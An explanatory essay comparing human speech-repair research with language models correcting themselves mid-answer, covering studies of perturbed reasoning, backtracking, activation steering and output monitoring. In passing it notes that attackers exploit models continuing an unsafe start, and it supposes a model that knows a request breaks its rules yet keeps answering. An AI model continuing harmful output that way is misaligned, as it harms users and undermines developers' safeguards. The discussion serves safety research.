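# Mid-generation self-correction in language models and what speech repair research suggests about recovery from bad outputs

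## How people repair speech and how language models produce text

In speech repair, speakers interrupt themselves to correct what they are saying. It is common in ordinary talk, and psycholinguists have recorded and measured it for decades. Language models sometimes produce something that looks similar, writing "wait" or "however" partway through a wrong or harmful answer and then changing direction. Often they continue the answer without correcting it.

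For *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) recorded people describing routes through patterns of coloured dots. One speaker said, "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue." The speaker says "left" by mistake, gets two words further, stops, says "uh", then goes back to "from" and replaces "left" with "pink".

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a written example, an answer by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to a school arithmetic problem. The problem asks what Eliza earns in a 45-hour week if she is paid $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime. The answer first multiplies her regular rate by 1.5 to get $15 an hour for overtime, then continues: "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate". It recalculates with $12 and gets the correct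 total, $460. This correction has the same four parts as the spoken example.

| Part | Spoken repair | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reparandum (the stretch that the repair replaces) | "left" | "1.5 times", with the $15 that follows from it |
| Cutoff (the moment of stopping) | after "again to" | after the sentence that ends in $15 |
| Editing term (a word or sound between cutoff and repair) | "uh" | "However" |
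| Repair | "from pink again to blue" | 1.2 times, so $12 an hour |

The labels fit the second case more loosely. The model's text does not break off mid-phrase, and "However" is already part of the new sentence. More importantly, the model did not make the mistake. Silver and colleagues let Llama write the start of a solution, had a larger model change one detail, and returned the altered text to Llama as if it were Llama's own. The altered text ended at $15, so "However" is the first word Llama added, and the experimenters had in effect chosen the cutoff. Such recovery was also unreliable. On the problem set that includes this one, the same model solved 96.4% of problems when left alone and 43.1% after a change of this kind to its opening.

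### Levelt's dot patterns

Levelt's repairs were a by-product of an experiment on how people put complicated information in order. He asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe 53 patterns of dots with lines between them, clearly enough that a listener could draw each pattern from the tape. The resulting 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, about one for every three. Speakers averaged 18.1 repairs each, with a range from 1 to 49.

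The experimenter has the pattern, so he can check a colour word or a direction against it. But the descriptions are a narrow kind of talk, mostly colours and directions, and the rate of one repair in three descriptions may not hold for conversation. Sorting repairs into types also took some judgement. In the largest batch scored by the same two judges, they initially agreed on 73% of cases and settled the rest by discussion or with a third judge, usually Levelt himself.

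In Levelt's account, a repair typically has three phases. In the first, speakers monitor their own speech, detect trouble and interrupt themselves. They do this to fix errors, but also to replace wording that was true but unclear. Levelt supposed that speakers check their own words, both before and after saying them, with the same faculties they use to understand other people, and that they stop almost as soon as they detect trouble.

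The second phase is hesitation, a pause that often includes an editing term. *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech* (Levelt, 1984), a shorter account of the same recordings, reported editing terms in 62% of the repairs that fixed an error and in 28% of those that only improved the wording. Speakers use "no" and "sorry" mostly when fixing errors, and they are more likely to say "uh" the sooner they stop after the trouble. A listener therefore learns something from the editing term before hearing the correction.

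The third phase is the repair itself, in which the new words have to fit the old ones. In Levelt's example, "Is he seeing, er interviewing patients?" is grammatical, but "Is he seeing, er he interviewing patients?" is not, although anyone would understand it. The same correction, "he interviewing patients", is grammatical after "Is she, er". Whether a repair is grammatical depends on its relation to the utterance that the speaker broke off, so speakers must keep some record of that utterance's structure and build on it. They also help the listener, since the editing term and the first word of the correction are nearly always enough to show where the correction belongs.

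The total of 959 includes 236 cases, about a quarter, in which the speaker only hesitated or repeated a word and changed nothing. Levelt counted these as covert repairs, corrections made before the error is spoken, but it is almost always impossible to tell what the speaker was checking, or whether anything was wrong.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in a loop. The program cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding a contribution to a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, often partly at random, adds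 it to the end of the text and starts the loop again.

For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

p(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The answer tokens to the right of each bar are the prefix, the part already written, and nothing in the loop removes a token from it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, call this a limitation of text generation "almost by definition". If the model samples a bad token, it can respond only by adding more tokens, all of which depend on a prefix that still contains the bad one. That dependence is the worse problem for safety. Zhang and colleagues observe that models tend to go on producing similarly unsafe text when an answer has started out unsafe, and people who attack safety training exploit this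 tendency.

Speakers cannot unsay a word either. Because some voice systems share this constraint, engineers have written speech repair into their instructions. *RelayS2S* (2026) describes a system in which a fast component starts talking and a slower model takes over. The slower model's instructions state that the opening has already been played and "cannot be taken back". If the opening was wrong, the model is to repair it aloud with a phrase such as "wait, I mean". In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a small model likewise writes the opening and a larger one continues. When the opening is poor, one version of the instructions calls for a "HUMAN SELF-REPAIR pivot", which is a bridging sentence of at most twelve words that does not explain the mistake.

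The text the loop produces depends on the model's training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue any text plausibly. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or preferences. Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers and makes those answers more probable. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and shifts probability towards the better one. Developers use fine-tuning to teach behaviours such as refusal, which means answering a harmful request by declining it.

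Zhang and colleagues call this standard approach prevention, because it tries to keep a model from writing unsafe text at all. They contrast it with recovery, which starts after the model has already written unsafe text. Supervised fine-tuning does not ordinarily train models to recover, because its examples contain no unsafe openings to recover from. Developers who have collected unsafe answers leave them out at this stage, since training on them would make the model more likely to produce such text.

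Many models also write out reasoning, usually called *chain of thought*, before they answer, and the user may never see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that such reasoning gives people a chance to check what a model is doing, because it is in human language. The UK AI Security Institute counts reading it among the oversight techniques that developers now use, but warns that text-based reasoning may not last. Hidden reasoning also complicates the comparison with speech. If a model makes an error there and corrects it before the answer begins, this looks like a covert repair to the user. For the model it isn't one, because the faulty tokens remain in the text on which the answer depends.

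### What counts as mid-generation self-correction

Mid-generation self-correction happens when a model changes course within one answer, without a new message from the user. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use the term slightly more narrowly, for cases where an experimenter inserts an error into the answer and the model fixes it as it continues. They altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, and classified 21,238 continuations. About 28% followed the altered step to a wrong answer. In the rest, the model either stated a correction or, more often, ignored the altered step.

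Those last two groups were hard to separate. Jia and Mu used a second language model as judge, and the share of unharmed continuations it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions. Human annotators using the study's definitions classed many of the supposed corrections as silent. Self-correction rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correction.

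In an example from Silver and colleagues, the altered text of Gemma 2 27B subtracts 498 pounds from 125 in a problem about two people's combined weight. The model completes the line with "= 623 pounds", the sum of the two numbers, so the answer is right even though the minus sign remains. There is no editing term or other sign in the text that the model detected the error. Studies therefore need to measure detection (whether the model notices the fault) separately from correction success (whether what it writes next is better).

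Errors can also arise without anyone changing the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of models as they answered how-to questions, to steer them towards an unrelated topic. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. It restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. The models in the study never restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers.

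The models made no repairs in their undisturbed answers, compared with Levelt's one repair in three descriptions, but those answers were good (a judge gave them about 91 points out of 100) and left little to repair. The more useful contrast is that Levelt's speakers made their own errors and fixed them unprompted, whereas much of what researchers know about models comes from errors the researchers caused. McKenzie and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length are an exception, because they do backtrack unprompted.

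Revision on request is different because the model finishes its answer before a further message asks it to review what it wrote. Silver and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which models often did worse after such a review when they had no outside help. The request is also a hint that the answer may contain a fault.

A separate filter, a second program that reads a model's output and blocks it, also falls outside the definition because the model itself detects nothing. Some systems are borderline. In *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), a monitoring signal interrupts an answer while the user is already receiving it. The model then gets a new instruction to repair the answer and continues from the frozen prefix. The result reads like one answer that corrects itself midway, but the model would have carried on without the interruption. The two systems with a fast opening are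 also borderline, because the model that makes the repair did not write the faulty words and was instructed to look for them.

The term "self-repair", which appears in Levelt's title, is the most likely source of confusion, because researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, use it differently. They mean that when they disable one component of a model, later components often make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for smaller parts and found it incomplete and very uneven. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3.

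The apparent compensation when part of a model is removed may not be a response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models judging statements true or false and found components that constantly push against the main signal, in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this push, which can look like other components compensating for the loss. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 followed a proportional rule, and 52 of those worked against the signal. All of this happens while the model computes a single token, before any word appears, so there is no reparandum or cutoff, and the result doesn't show whether a model can turn back from a half-written sentence.

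That ability matters most for harmful answers, but the overtime problem is a poor guide to them. Its question contained the right figure, so the model could check its error against that figure. When a user asks for something harmful and the model has begun to supply it, both the request and the partial answer favor continuing, so any tendency to stop has to come largely from training. This raises the questions of when a model can catch and stop an answer that is already partly harmful, and how training can help it do so.

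## Which bad outputs resemble speech errors

How easily a speaker or model catches a fault depends largely on what it can compare its words with. Levelt sorted his 959 repairs on this basis, by the question speakers seemed to be asking about their own utterance.

| Kind of repair | Speaker's question | Example (translated from Dutch) | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Am I making an error? | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" | 399 | 42% |
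| Appropriateness | Do I want to say it this way? | "with a blue spot, a blue disc at the upper end" | 290 | 30% |
| Change of message | Do I want to say this now? | "We go straight on or... We come in via red" | 10 | 1% |

The other 260 were the 236 covert repairs and 24 that were too confused to classify.

Of the errors, 369 were wrong words. Only 8 were wrong sounds, such as "unut" for "unit", and 22 were sentences that the speaker could not complete grammatically. In the appropriateness repairs, the first wording was correct but unsuitable. The largest group, 129, replaced a term with another that was usually more precise. Another 46 removed an ambiguity, as when a speaker noticed that "the middle" could mean the middle of the pattern or of the paper, and 47 made the wording consistent with what the speaker had said earlier. The remaining 68 could have been made for either precision or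 consistency. These figures include only the faults that speakers repaired, and Levelt estimates that speakers never repair roughly half of their errors.

Speakers also treat wrong words and unsuitable words differently when they stop. They broke off inside the faulty word in 23% of error repairs but in only 7% of appropriateness repairs. Levelt thinks that cutting a word short signals to the listener that the word is wrong, so speakers finish a word that is merely imprecise. When they finish a wrong word, he thinks, they have usually not noticed the error yet. *Word interruption in self-repairing* (Brédart, 1991) tested this account on a new collection of 1,225 repairs and confirmed two of its predictions. Speakers cut off long wrong words more often than short ones, which the account predicts because a long word leaves more time to notice the error. Length mattered less for unsuitable words,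 which speakers tend to finish anyway.

### The objection from intention

In each kind of repair, the speaker has something to measure the words against, and for a wrong word it is the word the speaker meant to say. This invites an objection to comparing harmful answers with speech errors at all:

1. A speech monitor finds trouble by comparing an utterance with what the speaker intended.
2. A model that complies with a harmful request produces what it computed it should produce.
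3. So the answer matches the intention.
4. So a monitor of this kind has nothing to detect.

The first premise leaves out part of what speakers do. In Levelt's account, speakers check their speech against their intention and also against standards of production, which cover grammar, speed and loudness as well as slips of the tongue. The appropriateness repairs also count against the premise. A speaker who changes "blue spot" to "blue disc" had already expressed the intended idea correctly, since a blue disc is a blue spot. Experiments on taboo slips suggest that speakers check words for social acceptability as well.

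A defender of the objection can answer that the speaker had a wider intention, to let a listener draw the pattern, and that "spot" served it badly. Levelt describes some of these repairs as adjusting the message in light of the original intention and the context. That seems right, so the repairs show only that speakers can find fault with the exact words they meant to say when those words fail some further standard. They don't show that speakers apply moral standards in this way, since people describing coloured dots had no reason to withdraw a description as hurtful. In Levelt's example of a changed message, the speaker only reorders the description. A model that breaks off a harmful answer gives up the task, which none of Levelt's kinds of repair covers.

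If "computed it should produce" means the token with the highest score, the second premise is sometimes false, because the program often picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 and a wrong one 0.02. The program will write that wrong digit about once in fifty tries, much as a speaker sometimes says "red" when they mean "black". A harmful answer several paragraphs long is hard to explain as a run of unlucky draws, though a single unlucky word near the start might lead to one.

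The phrase could also refer to the behaviour that developers were training for. A harmful answer does then conflict with the developers' wishes, but the model can detect the mismatch only if training has given it some working version of those wishes. For self-correction, the most useful reading is the verdict the model would reach if it assessed its text against the standards it learned in training. Writing a text and assessing it are different tasks, so a model may create a mismatch by writing something that it would judge unacceptable.

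Researchers have to infer intentions in people too. Levelt concedes that the speaker who said "red" for "black" may have misread the pattern and meant "red" at the time. A slip is a more likely explanation for some of his other data. In 28 of 187 repaired colour names, the wrong colour was the one the speaker was due to mention next, as in "Entrance to yellow eh to grey. Go on to yellow". Chance would have produced about 19 such cases. So at least some of these speakers had planned the right colours and used one too early. Researchers can read a model's score for each token directly, but a score for the next token is not an intention for the whole answer.

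The premise can also become false partway through an answer. Van Wijk and Kempen (1987), in *A Dual System for Producing Self-Repairs in Spontaneous Speech*, created this situation deliberately. They asked participants to describe drawings of a man and a clown and to respond as quickly as possible to any change. As a participant spoke, a detail of the drawing might change, so that a moustache became a pair of glasses. A typical repair would be "the man with the moustache, uh, glasses". "Moustache" matched both the picture and the speaker's intention until the picture changed, so the speaker had not misspoken.

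Something similar can happen to a model when its own answer reveals what a disguised request was about. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku began a dangerous answer before it had recognised the subject, and then declined, which shows that a repair can start without a slip. The parallel with the drawings is incomplete, because the participants knew that changes were coming and had been told to react.

Van Wijk and Kempen also classified repairs by their form, such as whether the speaker goes back to an earlier word, rather than by the speaker's motives. Researchers can classify repairs in a model's text the same way, without first deciding what the model intended. But this kind of classification cannot explain why a model failed to repair something.

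The objection still holds for harmful answers that the model would approve at every stage. If we replace "intention" with "judgement" in the argument, these answers match the model's judgement, so no self-monitor that relies on that judgement can catch the fault.

### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error similarly distinguish faulty execution from faulty intention. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines about 1,000 incidents and defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Someone who means to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but throws it into the toilet has made a slip. Norman does not count errors in choosing a goal or making a decision as slips. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (Norman, 1983) states explicitly that the intention behind a slip is proper but the result does not conform to it.

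Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, uses "mistake" for actions that go as planned when the plan itself is inadequate. In his medical examples, a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, even if the physician writes down the result exactly as calculated.

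Harmful answers fit this scheme awkwardly, because the test in Reason's chapter is whether the actions achieved their desired outcome, and a harmful answer that gives the user exactly what he asked for may pass. Reason's 1990 definition of a mistake, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, is wider and includes failures of judgement "involved in the selection of an objective". When a model understands a harmful request and helps with it, the fault lies in the objective, so the answer is a mistake under the wider definition.

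Norman wrote that in such cases, "If the intention is incorrectly specified, the error cannot be noted", at least by the system that controls the action. The objection from intention reaches the same conclusion, but it holds only in these cases. However, Norman was theorising about people, and he collected his examples without trying to measure how often people detect each type of error.

### Four hard cases

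**A wrong digit in a sum.** Suppose a model works out that Eliza earned $400 for regular hours and $60 for overtime, then gives the total as $470. Checking the total requires only the two numbers already in the text, not knowledge of what the model intended. Of the four errors, this one is most like saying "red" for "black".

The digit may still have more than one cause. If the program drew an unlikely token, recalculating will probably give $460, but if the model tends to add these numbers wrongly, recalculating may repeat the error. Similarly, a pharmacist who sees only the wrong dose from one of Reason's two physicians cannot tell whether the physician miswrote it or used the wrong formula. An apparent slip can therefore be a mistake, which recalculating is much less likely to reveal.

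A model can include one insulting phrase in a long answer that is otherwise sound. For example, it might explain a tax form correctly over two pages but remark in the middle that only an idiot would have missed the deadline. Checking the explanation against the tax rules will not catch the insult. The model has to compare the phrase with a standard for how to address people, which it must have learned in training. The courteous text around the phrase may help the model notice the insult, because it stands out by contrast.

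Correcting an insult in an explanation resembles an appropriateness repair, since the model can replace a few words and keep the rest. But a speaker who changes "spot" to "disc" doesn't need to retract "spot", because it was true and harmless. An insult affects the user as soon as they read it, and a politer phrase afterwards doesn't undo that. The correction would therefore come too late if the model finished the insult before replacing it, as speakers do with unsuitable words.

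A model can begin a dangerous answer before it has understood the request. To catch this error, it has to reread the request in light of what the answer contains and compare the two. Checking each sentence against the plan finds no error, because the plan was based on a misunderstanding of the request.

Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the van's mirror but said "window" instead. The passenger asked what he should do, and the driver kept saying "window" through several frustrating exchanges. Norman suggests that the driver was monitoring the pronunciation of the word, when the error was in the choice of word. Catching the dangerous answer requires checking an even earlier step, the interpretation of the request.

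A model that answers a disguised request as if it were an ordinary question has made an error that can be classed as either a slip or a mistake. Norman classes misreading a situation as a slip, specifically a mode error, because the action suits the situation the person believes they are in. One of his examples, taken from Reason, is a man who picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Reason also counts misread signals as slips, but he counts applying a good rule to the wrong problem as a mistake. The label matters less for recovery than the fact that the model already has a standard by which the answer is unacceptable. It needs to detect that the standard applies, and the text of the answer can supply the missing information as it grows.

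**A harmful answer that the model regards as acceptable.** Suppose a user asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly relative into changing her will, and the model treats this as ordinary help with family correspondence. The model has understood the request and the letter meets its own standard, so neither rereading the request nor checking the letter against that standard will reveal the problem. Finding it requires an outside check, such as a person or a separate filter. A second model helps only if it judges such letters differently, and one with similar training may not. Further training could also change the first model's judgement, so that similar letters would later fail its own check.

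An outside check will not always settle the matter. Reason's later book *A Life in Error*, reviewed in Darby's *Error Messages* (2014), observes that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can be debatable even after detection. People also disagree about whether a model should help with many borderline requests. If a filter blocks an answer that the model judged acceptable, the filter may be wrong.

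A harmful answer can look identical to this one but have a different cause. Darby recounts that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster led Reason to study violations, in which people knowingly depart from safe procedures. The operators began their test with an unintended slip that left the reactor's power too low, then deliberately carried on. A model might similarly detect that a request breaks its rules and still continue the answer. Its standard and its judgment of the request would both be correct, so better detection would not help unless that judgment also changed the tokens that followed.

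## How speakers detect their own errors before and after speaking

Speakers catch many of their own errors. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, cite a reanalysis of an old collection of slips in which speakers had corrected 70–80% of their wrong sounds and 50–63% of their wrong words. The simplest way to catch an error is to listen to oneself, which psycholinguists call the outer loop. This is too slow to explain some corrections, such as an example in Riès's *Monitoring and Control* where a speaker says "v- horizontal", dropping "vertical" after its first sound. The speaker had no time to hear the sound, recognise the error and stop, so the reaction must have begun earlier, through an inner loop that checks words before the speaker says them.

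Speakers also notice errors they cannot hear. *Monitoring via the Perceptual Loop* (Zarges, 2011) describes an experiment by Postma and Noordanus in which people recited tongue twisters and reported their own mistakes. They could do this when they spoke silently, only mouthed the words, or had their voices drowned out by noise in their headphones, although they reported more mistakes when they could hear themselves. Even with the noise, speakers still feel their lips and tongue move and hear some sound through the skull. Noise impairs detection of some errors more than others. In a study by Lackner and Tuller, it reduced detection of consonants formed in the wrong part of the mouth from 92% to 84%, and detection of voicing errors, such as "b" for "p", from 72% to 19%.

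Researchers broadly agree that both loops exist but disagree about how the inner one works. The three main theories are easiest to compare using one example, where someone means to name a picture of a cat but says "dog".

### The perceptual loop

In Levelt's theory, speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people. Suppose a speaker intends to name a cat but selects "dog" by mistake and assembles its sounds. Before the speaker says the word, the comprehension system works out its meaning. The monitor compares this meaning with the intended message, finds that they differ and signals the speaker to stop. If the signal comes too late, the speaker says "dog" and hears it, and the monitor makes the same comparison again through the outer loop.

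This arrangement uses only the mechanisms people already use for listening. Levelt also argued that speakers have "little or no access" to the process of producing speech, so they can check only its result. An older proposal put a separate monitor at every stage of production, each with its own copy of the correct result. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, repeats the objection that a stage that already had the correct result should have produced it in the first place.

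If Levelt is right, people should detect the same kinds of error in their own speech as in other people's. They catch more errors when listening to others, but the proportions of wrong meanings and wrong sounds are the same in both cases. People should also process the words they plan to say like words they hear. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, cites an experiment in which people looked at pictures and, without saying the name, pressed a button if it contained a given sound. Their speed depended on how far that sound was from the point where the word becomes different from every other word in the language. The same point affects how quickly people recognise words they hear. Gauvin and Hartsuiker reply that nobody in this task was speaking aloud, and that the effect may only reflect how predictable the next sound was.

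Experiments with audible speech support the theory less well. People who hear "beaker" tend to glance at the written word "beaver". When Huettig and Hartsuiker had people name pictures with similar-sounding written words in view, the glances came only after they had started speaking, as if they had not heard the planned word internally. Roelofs answers that people move their eyes before speaking only when the task gives them a reason to. A result from Nooteboom and Quené is harder to reconcile with the theory, which attributes late corrections to the outer loop. They drowned out speakers' voices with noise, and this did not change how often speakers detected errors late.

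### Competition between candidate words

Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, proposed a monitor that can detect errors without understanding the word. She also published the theory with Dell and Schwartz that year. In their computer model, a picture of a cat activates features such as "feline", "meowing" and "animal". These features activate the word "cat", but "animal" also partly activates "dog", and random noise disturbs both words' activation. After eight time steps the model selects the most active word, and after eight more it selects the most active sounds.

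When "cat" wins, it is usually far ahead. When "dog" wins by accident, "cat" is usually close behind. The monitor therefore looks at the gap between the two highest activation levels:

gap = a₁ − a₂

A small gap between two activations means high conflict, and the monitor treats the choice as an error if the conflict passes a threshold. Activations of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 0.8, so conflict is low, while activations of 0.3 and 0.3 have no gap, so conflict is high. Nozari uses these cases to criticise a button-pressing study that counted against the theory, because the study measured conflict by multiplying the activations, which gives 0.09 in both cases. In the simulations of speech, the monitor used one threshold to catch about half the errors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of correct words.

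This monitor works without reference to the word the speaker intended. Nozari compares it to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any knowledge of what a fire is. She thinks this explains why some people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, say "dog... no" without offering another word. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz, such bare rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%). But the perceptual loop can also explain them, because someone may know that a picture does not show a dog but be unable to find the word "cat".

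The conflict theory implies that a confident error will go undetected, because if "dog" wins by a wide margin, there is no conflict to detect. Lind and Hartsuiker (2020) note in *Self-Monitoring in Speech Production* that the signal indicates only that an error is likely, so the repair process cannot tell from it what was wrong, or perhaps even which word was wrong.

Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger, in *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, found a case where the two theories predict opposite results. Just after bilingual speakers switch languages, the languages interfere more with each other, which should raise conflict and make errors easier to detect. But switching also impairs comprehension, so a monitor based on comprehension should become worse at detecting errors. They measured how often speakers repaired words that had slipped in from the wrong language, and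 concluded that interference triggers error detection.

The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. A similar electrical signal appears 50–150 milliseconds after people begin a wrong response, whether they are speaking or pressing buttons, which fits a general detector of conflict. But Acheson and Hagoort (2014), in *Twisting tongues to test for conflict monitoring in speech production*, found no correlation between people's signals in a tongue-twister task and their signals in two standard conflict tasks. Gauvin and Hartsuiker think the tasks may have been too different.

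### Predicting the result

Forward-model accounts come from research on movement. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain may predict where the hand will go and how that will feel, and adjust the movement if the prediction fails. In Pickering and Garrod's version for speech, deciding to refer to a cat starts two processes. The slower one produces the actual word, while the faster one uses past experience to predict the meaning, word and sounds that should result. If the slower process produces "dog", a comparator detects a mismatch with the predicted "cat", starting with the meaning.

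Hickok's version covers only sounds and movements. Choosing a word activates both a target for how it should sound and a plan for moving the mouth, and a correct plan switches the target off. If the speaker chooses "cat" but plans "gat", the target stays active, and this leftover activity is the error signal. Such a monitor would not detect the error in our running example, because once the speaker has chosen "dog", the target and the plan are both for "dog".

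If speakers use forward models to predict how their own speech will sound, their brains should respond less to the sounds they expect. The auditory cortex does respond less when people speak than when they listen to recordings of themselves. When experimenters alter the voice a speaker hears through headphones, the response grows with the size of the alteration. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that this second result may show only that the auditory cortex processes sound.

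It is also unclear how detailed the prediction should be. It has to be ready before the word, so it must leave things out. If it leaves out voicing, the speaker cannot use it to detect saying "b" for "p", but if it leaves out nothing, it is hard to see why the speaker needs the slower process at all. Nozari adds that comparison requires separate representations of the predicted and actual output. Speakers have these for sounds and movements, but she knows of no evidence that they have two separate representations for words.

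### When comprehension and error detection come apart

If speakers find their errors by understanding their own speech, people who understand speech poorly should miss their own errors. One woman with undamaged hearing had almost completely lost the ability to make sense of sounds, and could not reliably identify the sounds of kissing, typing or a mooing cow. Yet she corrected many of her own speech-sound errors, or tried to, while ignoring her errors of meaning. Other patients understand speech well but miss their own errors, and some of them can still detect errors in another person's speech.

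A patient known as G., who had Broca's aphasia, a disorder that makes speech halting, dealt with wrong sounds in a listening task almost as well as healthy people (84% against 86%). In G.'s own speech, only 38% of such errors ended in a successful repair. Gauvin and Hartsuiker take this as a sign that monitoring one's own speech and monitoring other people's can fail separately. But the 38% counts only successful repairs. G. often made several attempts at a word, so G. must have detected many of the errors G. failed to repair.

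Group studies disagree about whether comprehension is related to self-monitoring. Nickels and Howard found no relation between comprehension and attempts at self-correction in 15 people with aphasia. Nozari's dissertation likewise found no significant relation between patients' comprehension and their error detection, which was strongly related to their skill in producing words. But Roelofs cites a study that did find a relation between comprehension and self-monitoring, in 48 people who had had strokes.

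Roelofs also denies that the separate failures refute the theory that speakers monitor their speech through comprehension. In his version, speakers both understand the planned word and compare it with what they selected, so damage to the comparison alone would impair monitoring but not comprehension. The woman who could not recognise sounds was rather good at picking out pictures whose names rhymed, which suggests that her inner speech was intact. This is a fair answer for each patient, but it makes testing harder because the theory can now explain almost any combination of abilities in a single patient.

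In Nozari's model, one set of connections links meanings to words and another links words to sounds. Her strongest evidence is that, in patients, the estimated strength of the first set predicted only how often they detected errors of meaning, and that of the second predicted only how often they detected errors of sound. She and her colleagues have since found the expected link between production and the detection of wrong words in 62 children and in 20 bilinguals speaking their second language. Roelofs objects that the patients had said the wrong words aloud and may have heard them. That is possible, but listening alone would not explain why the detection of each kind of error varied with the strength of a different set of connections.

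### One monitor or several

Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that none of the theories is complete, because none explains both how people monitor their own and other people's speech and how one ability can fail without the other. Nor does any theory satisfactorily explain how noticing "dog" leads to saying "cat". Their own model extends the conflict theory to listening, with one network for producing words and a linked one for perceiving them. It also proposes that speakers correct errors when high conflict triggers a burst of arousal, which strengthens the active words and the connections between them. "Cat" should benefit most, since the picture keeps supporting it. In their simulations, this boost reduced errors of meaning, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that speakers use it.

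In an exchange with Roelofs in the same journal issue as this model, Nozari argues that speakers need several monitors: one that uses conflict to check word choice, one that uses predicted sensations to check control of the mouth, and one that uses conscious comprehension to check grammar and suitability for the audience. She reports typing experiments in which people were unaware of 10–20% of the errors they had just corrected, so at least some correction does not depend on awareness. Roelofs (2020) replies in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* that a monitor can use the comprehension system without being conscious, and that a single system is simpler than three.

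Lind and Hartsuiker, who introduced the exchange, saw little consensus. Some apparent differences between the inner and outer loops may be due to the kinds of error tested. *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production* points out that earlier research mostly tested the inner loop on word choice and social acceptability, and the outer loop on a mixture that included slips of articulation.

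### Stopping a taboo word before saying it

Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) studied slips that would have been offensive. They used a technique that primes people to exchange the first sounds of two words, so that "barn door" comes out as "darn boor". Participants silently read word pairs that set up one order of sounds, then had to say aloud a pair with the order reversed. The exchange would produce a taboo expression for some pairs, such as "tool kits", and a harmless one for others, such as "tool carts". The experimenters also recorded the skin's electrical response, which rises with emotional arousal.

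Participants made fewer taboo slips than harmless ones, but their skin response was larger on the taboo pairs, even when they said the words correctly. The usual explanation is that they made the slip internally, reacted to it and suppressed it before speaking. The skin response alone suggests only that the taboo words had become active, and the correct words may have been more active throughout. A later brain-imaging study found that taboo pairs produced more activity in a frontal region associated with stopping an action, which makes suppression more plausible.

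Conflict alone does not explain the result well, because the gap between two candidate words contains no information about whether either is obscene. Speakers could apply a stricter threshold to obscene words, but they would first have to detect that a word was obscene. They could do this by comprehending their inner speech, which would also fit Nozari's division of labour, in which comprehension deals with what suits an audience.

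The standard speakers apply when checking their speech can change with the setting. Slips of sound normally produce real words more often than chance, perhaps because speakers filter out nonsense before saying it. This tendency disappears when the task uses only nonsense words. But speakers' control over the standard seems limited, since they correct about the same share of their errors in experiments as in spontaneous talk, although one might expect them to be more careful in a laboratory.

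This experiment is the closest human case to a model stopping an offensive answer before it appears, but the participants wanted to say "tool kits", so the taboo phrase would have been an error even if it had been polite. The experiment shows that people are better at stopping a slip when it is offensive, not that they would stop an offensive phrase they had planned to say. Stopping a planned phrase is closer to what a model must do when it has begun to comply with a harmful request.

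### Hearing a word one did not say

The outer loop has its own weakness, in that speakers may believe what they hear. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this by having Swedish speakers name the colour in which a colour word was displayed while they heard their own voices through sound-isolating headphones. On four of the 250 trials, someone who said "grå" (grey) was meant to hear a recording of their own voice saying "grön" (green), or the reverse. The inserted word was always the one on the screen, so it was a believable mistake. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

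Participants detected only 32% of the exchanges, even counting vague suspicions, when the recording was timed to within 5–20 milliseconds of the spoken word, and about 56% when the timing was less accurate. In 77 of the 91 undetected exchanges (85%), participants took the inserted word to be their own. In 35 of these cases they reported having said it, and in the other 42 they thought they had made a mistake and corrected it, for instance with "I mean grey".

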